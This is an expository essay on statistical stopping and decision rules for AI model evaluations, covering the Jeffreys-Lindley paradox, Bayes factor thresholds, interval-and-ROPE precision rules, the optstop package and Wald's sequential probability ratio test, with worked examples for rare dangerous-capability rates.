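A prior concentrated on tiny effects reverses the verdict on the Princeton data. Dobyns, who worked at the laboratory, tried uniform priors that start at 50% and end at various points just above it. The Bayes factor is lowest when the range ends at 50.024%, where it is 0.0032, or about 300 to 1 against H0. He chose that end point after seeing the data, so 300 to 1 is the strongest result against H0 that a prior of this shape could give, not a fair summary of the evidence. Even so, the same data give odds of 19 to 1 for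 chance or 300 to 1 against it, depending on the prior under H1.

Ormerod and colleagues also simulated the experiment a million times at each of several true rates and sample sizes, to see how often a 5% significance test and the Bayes factor disagree. At the actual sample size, they often disagree when the effect is real but tiny. For a true rate of 50.02%, the formulas give disagreement in nearly 60% of samples. Disagreement becomes rare in much larger samples, and Ormerod and colleagues conclude that a true Lindley paradox has a vanishing probability. That is right if H0 is false. If H0 is true, a test at a fixed 5% level still rejects it in 5% of samples at any size, and when the sample is very large, the Bayes factor favours H0 in nearly all of those rejections. For the Princeton data, ten times as many pulses at the same observed rate would have raised z to 11.4, and the Bayes factor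 would then have counted overwhelmingly against an even split under the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior and Dobyns's narrow prior.

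## The case for Bayes factor thresholds

Harold Jeffreys knew that his test could favour a null hypothesis that a significance test would reject, and thought this was correct. If H0 is true, the observed rate should usually fall within one standard error of the null value. If H1 is true and the real rate could lie anywhere in a wide range, an observed rate that close to the null value is a coincidence. Wagenmakers and Ly quote Jeffreys's rule, which was to adopt "the less remarkable coincidence".

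He also calculated how likely the coincidence is. If the range has length m and the standard error is s, the chance under H1 that the estimate falls within one standard error of the null value is about 2s/m. In a test of a 50% null against a uniform prior from 0 to 1, 100 trials give a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the chance is 10%. With 10,000 trials, the standard error is half a percentage point and the chance is 1%. Under H0, it is about 68% in both cases.

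H1 includes rates that fit the data better than 50% does, but Jeffreys argued that anyone who picks out the best of them has made a selection after seeing the data and must allow for it. Otherwise H1 would always fit at least as well as H0, and no data could support H0. Averaging H1's fit over the prior allows for this automatically, because the rates that fit badly count too.

### The same p-value in a larger sample

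I. J. Good argued that the same p-value is weaker evidence against the null hypothesis (H0) in a larger sample, using examples that need no prior over a range of rates. In Wagenmakers and Ly's version of one example, a bag holds ten balls, some white and some black, and H0 is that five are white. Someone draws balls one at a time, with replacement. Getting 120 white in 200 draws, 429 in 780, or 9,690 in 19,000 gives a p-value of about 0.006 each time, so a 0.01 threshold rejects H0 in all three cases. The closest alternative to H0 is that six balls are white. The first result is 56 times as probable with six white balls as with five, but the second is slightly more probable with five, and the third is more probable with five by a factor of about 10^135.

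Success rates don't come in steps of 10%, so Good also gave a version for coins. He asked an imaginary student to name an alternative to 50% before any tosses. If the student picks 57% and the coin lands heads in 8,517 of 16,700 tosses, or 51%, the p-value is just under 0.01. Yet a fair coin makes this result about 10^51 times as probable as the student's coin does. With a large enough sample, a result with that p-value favors the fair coin over any alternative fixed in advance. If the student could choose after seeing the data, he could name 51%, which makes the result 28 times as probable as 50% does.

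Even in small samples, a result just significant at the 5% level gives odds of at most about 2 to 1 against H0 under a normal prior centred on the null value. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* gives a more general upper limit on BF10, 1/(−e p ln p), which is 2.5 at p = 0.05 and 8 at p = 0.01.

Jeffreys thought that anyone who keeps the cut-off at a fixed number of standard errors is in effect changing the prior as the sample grows, either by lowering the prior probability of H0 or by narrowing the prior under H1. He called the first option absurd, but Bartlett proposed something like the second in 1957, on the grounds that researchers plan large samples when they expect small effects. Wagenmakers and Ly object that support for H0 could then never build up. For example, if the prior's standard deviation is always three standard errors, the quantity A in the formula for normal data is always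 10, and BF01 can't exceed √10, or about 3.2. They add that researchers may collect large samples just because data are easy to get. Data are often easy to get in model evaluations, where another thousand short prompts may cost very little.

Egon Pearson, who helped found the theory of tests with fixed error rates, accepted part of the argument. He called it "quite legitimate" to lower the significance level as the sample grows, and doing so removes much of the conflict with Jeffreys.

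### Evidence for no effect

Jeffreys's interest in testing began with a problem about general laws. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad considered a population of n members in which the number with some property is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n. If an observer inspects m members and all have the property, the probability that the whole population has it is (m+1)/(n+1). After 100 confirmations in a population of 10,000, that probability is only about 1%. This result led Wrinch and Jeffreys to give a general law a prior probability of its own.

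Jeffreys gave the example of a breeding experiment that produces 459 offspring of one type and 137 of the other, where Mendel's 3:1 ratio predicts 447 and 149. Someone who only estimates would forecast the next experiment from the observed ratio, but Jeffreys thought a geneticist would forecast better by using 3:1. With a uniform prior, the Bayes factor is about 12 in favour of 3:1. A significance test would show only that the difference from 3:1 was not significant, which would also be the result with far too few offspring to tell whether the ratio holds.

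Data can favour "no effect" while giving strong evidence about the direction of any effect that does exist. Wagenmakers and Ly construct three data sets, with 20, 82 and 332 observations, in which the effect, if there is one, has a 98% probability of being positive. BF10 is 2, 1 and 1/2 respectively. If a positive effect meant that a model had got worse, an evaluator who started from even odds and had the largest data set could consistently believe that the model probably had not changed and that any change was probably for the worse. Reporting only one of these conclusions would be misleading.

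Some statisticians think that an exact null is never true, so evidence for it is worthless. Jeffreys answered that the burden of proof is on whoever proposes the more complicated hypothesis. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* gives a more useful answer, which is that whether to test an exact null depends on the case. Adding steroids to a standard chemotherapy could easily have almost no effect on a cancer, so it makes sense to test for zero difference. There is no reason to expect zero difference between chemotherapy and a new radiation treatment, so it is better to test which works better. By the same reasoning, an exact null suits a check that a model behaves the same after moving to new servers. It is much harder to defend for a newly trained model, because there is no particular reason to expect its success rate to equal its predecessor's 2%.

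### When both hypotheses predict badly

A Bayes factor only compares two hypotheses, so it can favor H0 even when H0 predicts the data badly, provided H1 predicts them worse. *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019) gives an example with 524 successes in 985 trials, a rate of 53.2%. If H0 sets the rate at 50% and H1 puts a uniform prior on it, BF01 is 3.344, enough to accept H0 at a cut-off of 3. The data favor H0 only because the uniform prior is so wide. A hypothesis that fixed the rate at 53.2% would predict the data about 7.5 times as well as H0, and any single rate from about 51.1% to 55.3% would predict them more than 3 times as well.

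A higher cut-off does not remove the problem. With 16,000 trials and a result 2.15 standard errors above 50%, the data favour H0 over the uniform alternative by 10 to 1, but they also favour the observed rate over H0 by 10 to 1. Larger samples make such conflicts more likely. *Bayes factors cannot provide evidence for the null hypothesis* raises a similar objection to practice in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers often test against a default alternative. The Bayes factor can then favour H0 even when the data are consistent with a medium or large effect.

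Defenders of Bayes factors agree that the measure is relative. In *The Butler, The Maid, And The Bayes Factor*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Quentin Gronau and Wolf Vanpaemel imagine a murder with two suspects, a butler and a maid. The weapon smells of the butler's body spray, so the evidence favours the butler over the maid as the culprit. DNA and a confession later show that an earl did it, but the smell still favours the butler over the maid as strongly as before.

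In their more extreme numerical example, all twelve zombies are hungry. H0 sets the rate of hunger at some value a, and H1 gives it a uniform prior from 0 to a. The probability of the data is a^12 under H0 and a^12/13 under H1, so the Bayes factor is 13 in favour of H0 whatever a is. H0 fits the data perfectly when a = 1, but when a = 0.25 it gives them a probability of about 1 in 17 million and is still favoured 13 to 1. Wagenmakers and his co-authors recommend checking whether either hypothesis describes the data acceptably before relying on the Bayes factor.

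That check would catch the zombies, but it would help little with the 985 trials. Their p-value against 50% is 0.045, so H0 fits only slightly badly, and the problem is the alternative hypothesis. If the evaluator had expected a rate between 50% and 60% and used a uniform prior over that range, BF01 would have been about 0.34, or nearly 3 to 1 against H0. The argument from coincidence is sound for the prior used in the calculation, but it supports a decision only if that prior describes an alternative the evaluator takes seriously, which a uniform prior from 0 to 1 rarely does.

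### How philosophers and statisticians read the paradox

The econometrician Aris Spanos made a related objection in a 2013 article, and Robert wrote his paper largely to answer it. Spanos used an example with a null of 20%, a p-value of 0.0027 and a BF01 of 8.1, which implies roughly half a million trials. He thinks people are prone to misreading both kinds of test, taking a small p-value as evidence for a particular alternative and a Bayes factor that fails to count against H0 as evidence for H0.

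His remedy, developed with the philosopher Deborah Mayo, is to ask how large a departure from H0 the data warrant. For a candidate rate above 20%, the analyst calculates how often that rate would produce a result less extreme than the observed one. If it would do so at least, say, 90% of the time, the data warrant the claim that the true rate is higher than the candidate. In the example, the highest candidate that passes is about 20.09%. The test still rejects H0, but the data warrant only the claim that the true rate exceeds 20% by more than about 0.09 percentage points.

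Robert objects that the analyst has to choose the 90% and then decide whether the excess matters, which amounts to an unstated loss function. He is right, although anyone certifying a model has to decide which excesses matter under any method. He also rejects the complaint that other rates fit better than H0, because those rates come from the data and would change if someone repeated the experiment, whereas the null value had a special meaning beforehand. This argument works well for Mendel's ratio but less well for a 2% baseline that is itself an estimate from an older model. Robert doesn't defend the usual cut-offs either. He treats a test as a choice between actions, so the cut-off should come from the losses, and he regards Jeffreys's scale as a formality.

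As Robert describes it, the philosopher Jan Sprenger's proposal replaces the Bayes factor with a score for how much predictive accuracy is lost by using the null value instead of the true one, averaged over the posterior. For the Princeton data, with their observed rate of 50.018%, the loss is about 0.00000007 per trial on the natural-log scale. Predicting with exactly 50% therefore loses almost no accuracy, whether or not 50% is exactly true. The score still needs a cut-off, and Robert points out that the theory doesn't supply one.

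*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wijayatunga, 2025) describes the paradox as a conflict between statistical and practical significance, and attributes it to analysts using an exact null as a stand-in for a small range of acceptable values. This explains the Princeton case well, since an excess of 0.018 percentage points could be real but too small to matter. The explanation doesn't help when a dangerous capability rises from 2% to 3%, a change that an evaluator may care about a great deal and that the Bayes factor can miss at 1,000 trials.

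### Planning a test around the thresholds

A careful user checks how likely such misses are before running the test, using Bayes factor design analysis. For a planned sample size, a prior and a pair of thresholds, this method calculates how often the test would reach each threshold if H0 were true and if it were false. The error rates in the ten-trial example came from this calculation, applied to success rates with a single look at the data. The table repeats it for larger samples, with a 2% baseline, a uniform alternative and a cut-off of 10 in both directions.

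| Trials | True rate | Certify (BF01 ≥ 10) | Flag (BF10 ≥ 10) | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 97% | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 47% | 9% | 44% |
| 4,000 | 2% | 98% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| 4,000 | 3% | 4% | 62% | 34% |

If a rise to 3% would matter, 1,000 trials are not enough, because the riskier model would pass the test almost half the time. With 4,000 trials, it would pass 4% of the time. The evaluator can calculate this before running any trials, and can then plan more trials, narrow the prior or raise the threshold for certification.

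Looking at the results during an experiment can save trials, but it makes the calculation harder. The chance of stopping at the second look depends on what happened at the first, so analysts have usually simulated thousands of complete experiments. Pawel and Held (2026), in *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs*, replace the simulation with a direct calculation. In one of their simulated experiments with a real effect, BF01 passed 3 after about 20 observations, then fell below 1/10 soon after the 50th. The experimenter would therefore have accepted H0 if the first look came early, but rejected it if the first look came later.

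Their method starts by turning each threshold on the Bayes factor into a boundary on the test statistic z. For normal data and a normal prior centred on the null value, setting BF01 equal to a threshold k and solving gives

z² = (ln A − 2 ln k) · A/(A − 1)

where A is 1 + nτ²/σ², as before. Suppose τ equals σ and the cut-off is 10 in both directions. After 100 observations, the experimenter stops for H1 if z is more than 3.05 from zero, and for H0 only if it is within 0.10. After 1,000, the boundaries are 3.39 and 1.52. Before the 99th observation, no result can produce a factor of 10 for H0, so a look at that stage can only end the test in favour of H1.

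Pawel and Held apply the method to a clinical trial of a drug for polycythaemia vera, a blood disease. The investigators expected 50% of the control group and 75% of the treated group to respond, which triples the odds of a response. They planned three looks, after 25, 50 and 75 patients per group. H0 is that the drug has no effect, and H1 is that it triples the odds exactly, so neither hypothesis needs a prior over a range. The estimate is the logarithm of the odds ratio. Write μ for its value under H1, which is ln 3 or 1.10, and s for its standard error. The Bayes factor is then

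BF01 = exp(μ²/(2s²) − zμ/s)

and it equals k when z = μ/(2s) − (s/μ) ln k. With 25 patients per group, s is 0.611 and μ/s is 1.80. For thresholds of 10 and 1/10, the boundaries are 0.90 − 1.28 = −0.38 and 0.90 + 1.28 = 2.18. The other looks work the same way.

| Patients per group | Stop for H0 if z is below | Stop for H1 if z is above | Chance of ending here if H1 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.38 | 2.18 | 37% |
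| 50 | 0.37 | 2.18 | 33% |
| 75 | 0.82 | 2.30 | 30% |

The last column comes from the joint distribution of z at the three looks. If H1 is true, z has a mean of μ/s at each look and a standard deviation of 1. Its values at two looks have a correlation equal to the square root of the ratio of their sample sizes, or 0.71 for the first two. The chance of stopping at the second look is the probability that z is between the boundaries at the first and outside them at the second. Standard software computes such probabilities from the multivariate normal distribution. (The 30% in the last row includes trials that end without a verdict.)

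The expected sample size is about 48 patients per group instead of 75 (25 × 0.37 + 50 × 0.33 + 75 × 0.30, with each sample size multiplied by the chance of stopping there). Pawel and Held put the chance of reaching the correct threshold by the third look between 80% and 90%, whichever hypothesis is true. Raising that chance to 90% with three looks requires a maximum of 87 patients per group if H0 is true and 102 if H1 is true, so a cautious planner would choose 102.

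In the real trial, BF10 was 9.2 at the first look, just short of the threshold. At the second look, 84% of treated patients and 60% of controls had responded, and BF10 was 27.9. The Bayes factor rule would have stopped the trial at that point, as the investigators did under a conventional design.

Adding looks at the data lowers the expected sample size. But when the maximum sample size is above about 110 patients per group, it also lowers the chance of a correct result, because each look is another opportunity to stop on misleading evidence. The chance of stopping on misleading evidence stayed below 5% in every version of the trial tested. How far these figures settle the dispute over optional stopping is a separate question.

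A planner who is unsure of the effect size can average these probabilities over a "design prior", which describes the effect sizes she expects. This prior can differ from the one used in the Bayes factor, which is often a default. The psychologists Felix Schönbrodt and Wagenmakers used simulation to plan a study this way. They expected two groups to differ by about half a standard deviation, give or take 0.1. For the Bayes factor, they used a one-sided version of a default prior from the work of Jeffreys and, more recently, Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues. They set the thresholds at 30 for an effect and 6 for no effect, and checked the Bayes factor after each added pair of participants, up to 100 per group, for a total of 61 checks.

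Pawel and Held's calculation gives a 70.3% chance of stopping for the effect, a 1.8% chance of wrongly stopping for H0, and an average of 69.4 participants per group. The simulation gave 70.6%, 1.6% and 69, but took about 20 minutes, while the calculation took a few seconds. They agree less well on the chance of wrongly finding an effect when there is none, which was 0.6% in the simulation and 0% in the calculation. The gap is small in absolute terms, but a planner who needs a very low error rate should check it by simulation.

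Model evaluators have a further reason to check, because the method assumes that z is approximately normal at every look. Pawel and Held warn that this may fail for success-or-failure data with few trials or extreme rates. A 2% baseline is extreme enough that the approximation is already poor for a single look. For such a test, the evaluator can compute exact stopping probabilities from the counts by tracking the probability of each possible count from one look to the next and removing the counts that have already crossed a threshold.

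## The case for stopping when the estimate is precise

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses, but an evaluator often just wants to know a model's success rate on a task. John Kruschke argued in a blog post, *Optional stopping in data collection* (2013), that researchers should keep collecting data until the credible interval is narrow enough, regardless of the result. Political pollsters already plan surveys to reach a margin of error of, say, three percentage points, and people would object if they kept calling voters until one candidate was ahead.

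A poll that stopped as soon as one candidate's lead looked large enough would tend to exaggerate the lead, because early figures vary by chance and the pollster would be likely to stop when chance had inflated it. Kruschke simulated coin tosses under four stopping rules, including a Bayes factor threshold and a rule that stops once the estimate is precise enough. When the true rate of heads was 65%, only the precision rule did not overestimate it.

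Estimation also avoids much of the trouble with wide priors, which affect a credible interval far less than they affect a Bayes factor.

### Comparing the interval with a range of rates

Kruschke bases the decision on the interval and a region of practical equivalence, or ROPE, which is a range around the null value that the evaluator treats as no different from it in practice. Kazin gives the example of a drug that helps 72.1% of men and 72.3% of women. With enough patients, the difference would be statistically significant, but a doctor might still treat the two figures as the same.

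The evaluator fixes the range before seeing the data, then compares it with the 95% highest density interval (HDI), which for a posterior with a single peak is the shortest interval that holds 95% of the probability. She accepts the null value if the whole interval is inside the range, rejects it if the whole interval is outside, and reaches no verdict if the interval crosses an edge. Accepting a baseline of 2% means that every rate in the interval is close enough to 2% for her purposes, not that 2% is the best estimate.

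Suppose an evaluator treats rates from 1% to 3% as equivalent to the 2% baseline. With 30 successes in 1,000 trials and a uniform prior, the credible interval runs from about 2.1% to 4.2%. This extends above 3%, so she reaches no verdict. The Bayes factor for the same data is 8.1 in favour of the baseline, so with a cut-off of 3 she would have certified the model. The interval rule is safer here because the data are compatible with a rate twice the baseline.

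### Three rules for ending a test

Kazin compared three stopping rules, all of which use this decision rule once testing ends. One is to stop at the first verdict. Another, Kruschke's, is to stop when the interval reaches a target width, whether or not it gives a verdict. The third, which Kazin proposed, is to stop once the interval has reached the target width and also gives a verdict.

He illustrates the difference with one sequence of fair-coin tosses, a ROPE of 45% to 55% and a target width of 8 percentage points. After 126 tosses, 63.5% were heads and the interval ran from 55.1% to 71.8%, so the first-verdict rule wrongly rejected a fair coin. The interval narrowed to 8 points at toss 598 but still crossed an edge of the ROPE, so Kruschke's rule ended the test without a verdict. At toss 804 the interval ran from 48.0% to 54.9%, and Kazin's rule correctly accepted the coin as fair.

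Kazin picked that sequence by hand, but he also simulated 5,000 others, each with up to 1,500 tosses of a fair coin.

| Stopping rule | No verdict | Wrongly rejects the fair coin | Median tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict, after at least 30 tosses | 1.8% | 6.3% | 521 |
| Target width | 62.1% | 0% | 599 |
| Target width and a verdict | 2.2% | 0% | 627 |

Requiring a verdict as well as the target width before stopping cut inconclusive results from 62.1% to 2.2%, and the median test needed only 4.7% more tosses.

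At 599 tosses the interval extends 4 points either side of the estimate, so it fits inside the range only if the observed rate is between 49% and 51%. The standard error is 2.04 points, so this happens about 38% of the time, and the other 62% of tests end without a verdict. Rejecting the coin would require an observed rate above 59% or below 41%. Those rates are more than four standard errors from 50%, and a fair coin produces such a rate about once in 100,000 sequences.

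So the protection against false positives comes mostly from the sample size. Kazin notes that his rule behaves roughly like the first-verdict rule with a minimum of about 600 tosses instead of 30. An evaluator could get nearly the same result by waiting until about 600 tosses to look for a verdict.

Kazin's rule also gives up part of Kruschke's principle, since the result again affects when testing ends. This seems to do little harm, because the observed rate can't move far from the true one by the time the interval is 8 points wide. Kazin found almost no bias in the estimates overall.

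A fair coin is an easy case because its rate is in the middle of the range. When Kazin set the true rate to 55%, the edge of the range, his rule reached a verdict in only 19% of sequences. It rejected the null value in about 10%, which was an error because he counts 55% as inside the range. A reader of Kruschke's post had worried that a test could go on forever in such a case. Kruschke replied, correctly, that detecting a tiny difference takes a large sample under any method. An evaluator still has to set a maximum number of trials and decide in advance what happens to a model that reaches it without a verdict.

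### Planning the number of trials

Because the stopping point depends on width, an evaluator can estimate it before she starts. After N trials the posterior has a standard deviation of about √(θ(1−θ)/(N+1)), and a 95% interval is 2 × 1.96 of these wide. Setting that width equal to a target ω and solving for N gives Kazin's planning formula:

N = 4z²θ(1−θ)/ω² − 1

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For a fair coin and a target of 8 points, N is 4 × 3.84 × 0.25/0.0064 − 1, or 599. Halving the target width roughly quadruples the number of trials.

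Kazin set the target width at 80% of the width of the ROPE. For a 2% baseline and a ROPE from 1% to 3%, that gives a target of 1.6 percentage points, which takes about 1,175 trials if the true rate is 2% and about 1,746 if it is 3%. A budget based on the baseline will therefore be too small when the new model is more dangerous than the old one. Kazin points out the same problem for a 70% baseline when the true rate is closer to 50%.

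Sometimes this much precision is unnecessary. If a model completes a dangerous task in 18 of its first 20 attempts, few evaluators would want to continue to the 215 or so trials needed for an 8-point interval at a rate of 90%. Another reader raised a similar objection with Kruschke about drug trials, where continuing can be unethical once the answer is clear. Kruschke's main reply was that stopping early biases the estimate. He also accepted that high-stakes tests may call for a full decision analysis that weighs the consequences of wrong decisions, errors in the estimate and collecting more data. A biased estimate may be acceptable to an evaluator who only has to decide whether to hold a model back.

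He also conceded that a researcher could cheat by testing until the interval excludes the ROPE, then claiming that its width at that point had been the target all along. To prevent this, the researcher has to record the target width before testing starts.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tool

Pilditch built a precision rule into optstop, a free software package for language model evaluations. He thinks Bayes factor stopping suits tests that decide between hypotheses stated in advance. But evaluators more often want to describe how well a model performs, he argues, and for that it is natural to stop once the estimate is precise enough to use. His argument is about what evaluators want to know, and it isn't evidence that Bayes factor stopping leads to more errors.

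Evaluators usually run each test item several times, so optstop works at two levels. It stops repeating an item once the interval for that item's success rate is narrow enough. It stops testing a group of items, such as those for one model on one benchmark, once the interval for the group's average rate is narrower than a width the user sets. The group estimate comes from a hierarchical model, in which each item's estimated rate depends on both its own results and those of the other items. The default is a 97% interval, and Pilditch's main experiments use a target width of 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

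Some groups would need impractically many trials to reach the target, so optstop has a fallback. It fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops if the slope is close to zero and not getting steeper. An interval's width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the slope eventually approaches zero even if the interval is still wide. Pilditch tested this fallback on simulated data, with its settings loosened so that it would end the tests. It saved 75% to 81% of the trials whether the target was 5 points or half a point. A test that ends this way may be far from the precision the evaluator asked for, so the report should state which rule ended it.

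When a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the optstop package makes its stopping rules stricter. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 5 points requires an interval narrower than 1 point. The fallback requires a slope five times flatter.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings: three types of score, each at low, middling and high performance. For right-or-wrong scores, he used GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems, which it solved about 5% of the time, and GPT-4o on two question-answering benchmarks, where it scored about 50% and 83%. For whole-number and continuous graded scores, he used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a writing benchmark and varied its performance by limiting the length of its answers. Each setting had about 200 items, with ten runs per item. He ran all the trials, recorded where optstop would have stopped, and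 compared the score at that point with the final score.

The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the average difference between the two scores was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The savings were largest for continuous scores, because each one carries more information than a pass-or-fail score. For pass-or-fail scores, the savings were 59% to 84%.

These are large savings for an ordinary benchmark, where a difference of 0.006 rarely matters. It matters more when successes are rare. On the mathematics problems the difference was also about 0.006, which is more than a tenth of the model's 5% success rate. The comparison also measures only what early stopping loses relative to the full run, which is itself an estimate and includes the trials from before the stopping point.

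Pilditch judged whether the differences were negligible using a ROPE of ±0.02 for right-or-wrong and continuous scores and a separate range for whole-number grades. He found equivalence in six of the nine settings and reached no verdict in the other three. When he pooled all nine, the estimated average difference was 0.0003, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to 0.003, well inside ±0.02. This is good evidence that stopping early did not raise or lower scores on average, but weaker evidence about any one setting.

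### Rates near zero

Kruschke acknowledged that a precision rule can bias the estimate if the interval's width depends on the rate, but he thought the effect was barely noticeable unless the rate was extreme. Rates in tests for dangerous capabilities are often extreme. With a uniform prior and a target width of 8 percentage points, a test that produces only failures ends after 35 trials, while a single success would extend it to about 56. The rule therefore stops sooner when the model looks safe. A model with a true success rate of 3% has a 34% chance of producing no successes in 35 trials.

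The extra caution in optstop is meant to deal with this problem. Pilditch tested it on simulated results with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the extra caution, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the tool stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

In that experiment, however, the safeguard applied to any estimate below 10%, while the package's default is 1%. The early estimate of 2.7% is above that default, so an evaluator using the default might not have been protected. The nine-setting test provides no evidence on this point, because its lowest success rate was about 5% and the safeguard never took effect.

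The tool also can't certify that an event is rarer than 0.25%. For numerical stability, its model for right-or-wrong scores keeps every item's success rate between 0.25% and 99.75%, so the estimated average for a group can't fall below 0.25% either.

### Which items the interval describes

A narrow interval is useful only if it usually contains the true rate. Pilditch checked this by simulating groups of 20, 50 or 100 items with ten runs each. Each item's success rate was drawn at random around a population average. For averages between 10% and 90%, the 94% intervals contained the population average only about 80% of the time.

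Pilditch attributes the shortfall partly to the small samples and partly to the model estimating the population average only indirectly. The second explanation accounts for nearly all of it. The interval describes the average rate of the items in the test, but the simulation checked it against the average of the population they came from. In this simulation, random item selection adds as much variance as randomness in the runs. The real error is therefore √2 times as large as the interval allows for, and a 94% interval should contain the population average about 82% of the time.

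If an evaluator cares only about the items in her test, the intervals are probably about right. But if the 100 prompts represent everything that users might ask, the intervals are too narrow. Running the same prompts more often will not fix this, because the uncertainty comes from having only 100 of them. She needs more prompts, but she can't learn that from a stopping rule based only on the width of this interval.

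### The range, the width and the scale

The interval rule doesn't require the evaluator to justify an exact null value, but the evaluator still has to choose the region of practical equivalence (ROPE), and that choice can change the verdict. With 30 successes in 1,000 trials, raising the ROPE's upper limit from 3% to 5% changes the result from no verdict to equivalence. In Pilditch's results, too, two of the three settings without a verdict used right-or-wrong scores, and widening the ROPE from ±0.02 to ±0.05 gave a verdict of equivalence in both.

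Kazin advises taking the range from standards in the field, such as the smallest improvement that patients would notice or the tolerances that engineers allow. Model evaluators have few such standards. Where none exists, he recommends checking how the result changes across several ranges. *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point ("Null") Hypothesis* quotes a related suggestion from Kruschke's textbook. The exact range hardly matters when the interval is far from the null value, or when the interval is very narrow and overlaps the null value. In between, the analyst can report how much of the posterior falls inside ranges of different widths. For the 30 successes, the probability that the rate is below 2.5% is about 14%, rising to about 45% for a limit of 3% and 94% for a limit of 4%. Someone deciding whether to release the model could learn more from those three numbers than from "no verdict".

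Kruschke argues in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* (2018) that similar considerations apply to choosing cut-offs for p-values and Bayes factors. He is right that all of these methods require judgement. An evaluator who can say that 3% is acceptable and 5% is not could also use that knowledge to choose a narrower prior for a Bayes factor. The advantage of the ROPE is that the judgement is about success rates, which an outsider can understand and dispute without knowing how a marginal likelihood works.

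The target width is also a choice, and it largely determines how many trials are needed. On three benchmarks with 1,500 planned trials in total, optstop used 117 trials with a target width of 0.2 and 608 with a target width of 0.05.

The verdict can also depend on the scale, which is a less obvious choice. Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, imagine a hamster that correctly identifies whether cheese is safe in 32 of 47 attempts. Its owners treat success rates from 47% to 53% as guessing. On the probability scale, the 95% HDI runs from 54.2% to 80.0%, so they reject guessing. On the odds scale (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the guessing range becomes 0.887 to 1.128 and the HDI runs from 1.02 to 3.61. The two overlap, so they reach no verdict, even though the data, prior and range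 are the same.

This happens because the HDI contains the values where the posterior density is highest, and changing the scale stretches some parts of the curve more than others. The effect can create or remove a verdict, but it can't turn acceptance into rejection. Etz and colleagues recommend using the interval between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the posterior instead, because it covers the same set of rates on every scale. The change is easy to make but requires more trials when successes are rare. With a uniform prior and no successes, the quantile interval needs about 23% more trials than the HDI to fit below the same upper limit.

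## The case for fixing error rates in advance

An evaluator can set a threshold for a Bayes factor, or a target width for an interval, without working out how often the rule will lead her to the wrong verdict. Under the approach taken by Egon Pearson and the statistician Abraham Wald, she first decides how often she can tolerate flagging a model that has not changed and certifying one that has got worse. She then looks for thresholds that keep both error rates within those limits.

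### Mayo's argument from severity

In *Severe Testing*, Mayo argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if false. As in her work with Spanos, she measures the test's severity by how often the data would have fitted the claim less well if the claim were false.

Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 1,000 trials and the claim is that its success rate is below 4%. A model with a 4% success rate would have had a 94% chance of succeeding more than 30 times, so the claim has passed a severe test. For the claim that the rate is below 3%, the corresponding chance is only 45%. A uniform prior gives almost exactly the same posterior probabilities for the two claims, because the posterior probability that the rate is below 4% equals the chance that a model at 4% would succeed more than 30 times in 1,001 trials.

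The posterior probability and the severity differ if the evaluator used the results to decide when to stop. If she checked after every hundred trials and stopped when the rate looked low enough, the posterior probability is still 94%. The severity is lower, because repeated checks make it more likely that a model with a true rate of 4% will look safe at least once.

A Bayes factor ignores the stopping rule in the same way, because the only data it uses are those observed. Mayo thinks this leaves it open to abuse. In one of her examples, a clinical trial finds no benefit from a treatment, and the researcher searches the data until some subgroup of patients appears to have done better. The Bayes factor for a benefit in that subgroup may be large, and it is the same whether the researcher chose the subgroup beforehand or found it by searching. A similar problem arises when an evaluator tests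 a model on 40 dangerous tasks and reports only the most alarming result. If each task has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold by luck, at least one will cross it 33% of the time.

Mayo was replying to Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who defended Bayes factors in 2023. They agree that the Bayes factor ignores the sampling plan, and many Bayesians consider this correct because results that an experiment could have produced but did not are not evidence about the hypotheses. Another answer comes from the statistician Jerome Cornfield, who argued in 1966 that anyone who worries about rejecting a true null hypothesis must think it may be true, and should therefore give it some prior probability. Mayo replies that this protection means missing real but small differences, as happens when a uniform prior favours a 2% baseline after 30 successes in 1,000 trials.

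Van Dongen and his co-authors also propose that strong evidence should require both a large Bayes factor and a test with a low probability of misleading results. Mayo finds this inconsistent, since on their own principles the second condition can't affect the evidence once the data are in. She has a point about their theory of evidence, but an evaluator who has to make a decision can reasonably demand both. Bayes factor design analysis lets the evaluator reject a rule whose error rates are too high before running the test.

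### Wald's test with two boundaries

In the 1940s Wald worked out how to derive the thresholds from the error rates. His sequential probability ratio test compares two exact success rates, for example 2% under H0 and 5% under H1. After each trial, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio, which here equals BF10. A success multiplies it by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5, and a failure multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or 0.969. She flags the model if BF10 rises to an upper boundary A, certifies it if BF10 falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise runs another trial.

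Let α be the chance of flagging a model whose rate is 2%, and β the chance of certifying one whose rate is 5%. Every sequence of results that ends in a flag is at least A times as probable under H1 as under H0. Adding up all these sequences shows that 1−β, the chance of a flag under H1, is at least A times α. Every sequence that ends in certification is at most B times as probable under H1 as under H0, so β is at most B(1−α). Treating both limits as equalities gives Wald's boundaries:

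A = (1−β)/α and B = β/(1−α)

With both error rates at 5%, A is 19 and B is 1/19. The cut-offs in Bhardwaj's test of exact pass rates follow from the same formulas.

Taking logarithms turns the boundaries into two parallel lines. After n trials, the evaluator flags the model if it has at least 0.0328n + 3.1 successes and certifies it if it has at most 0.0328n − 3.1.

| Trials so far | Certify at or below | Flag at or above |
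|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 7 |
| 200 | 3 | 10 |
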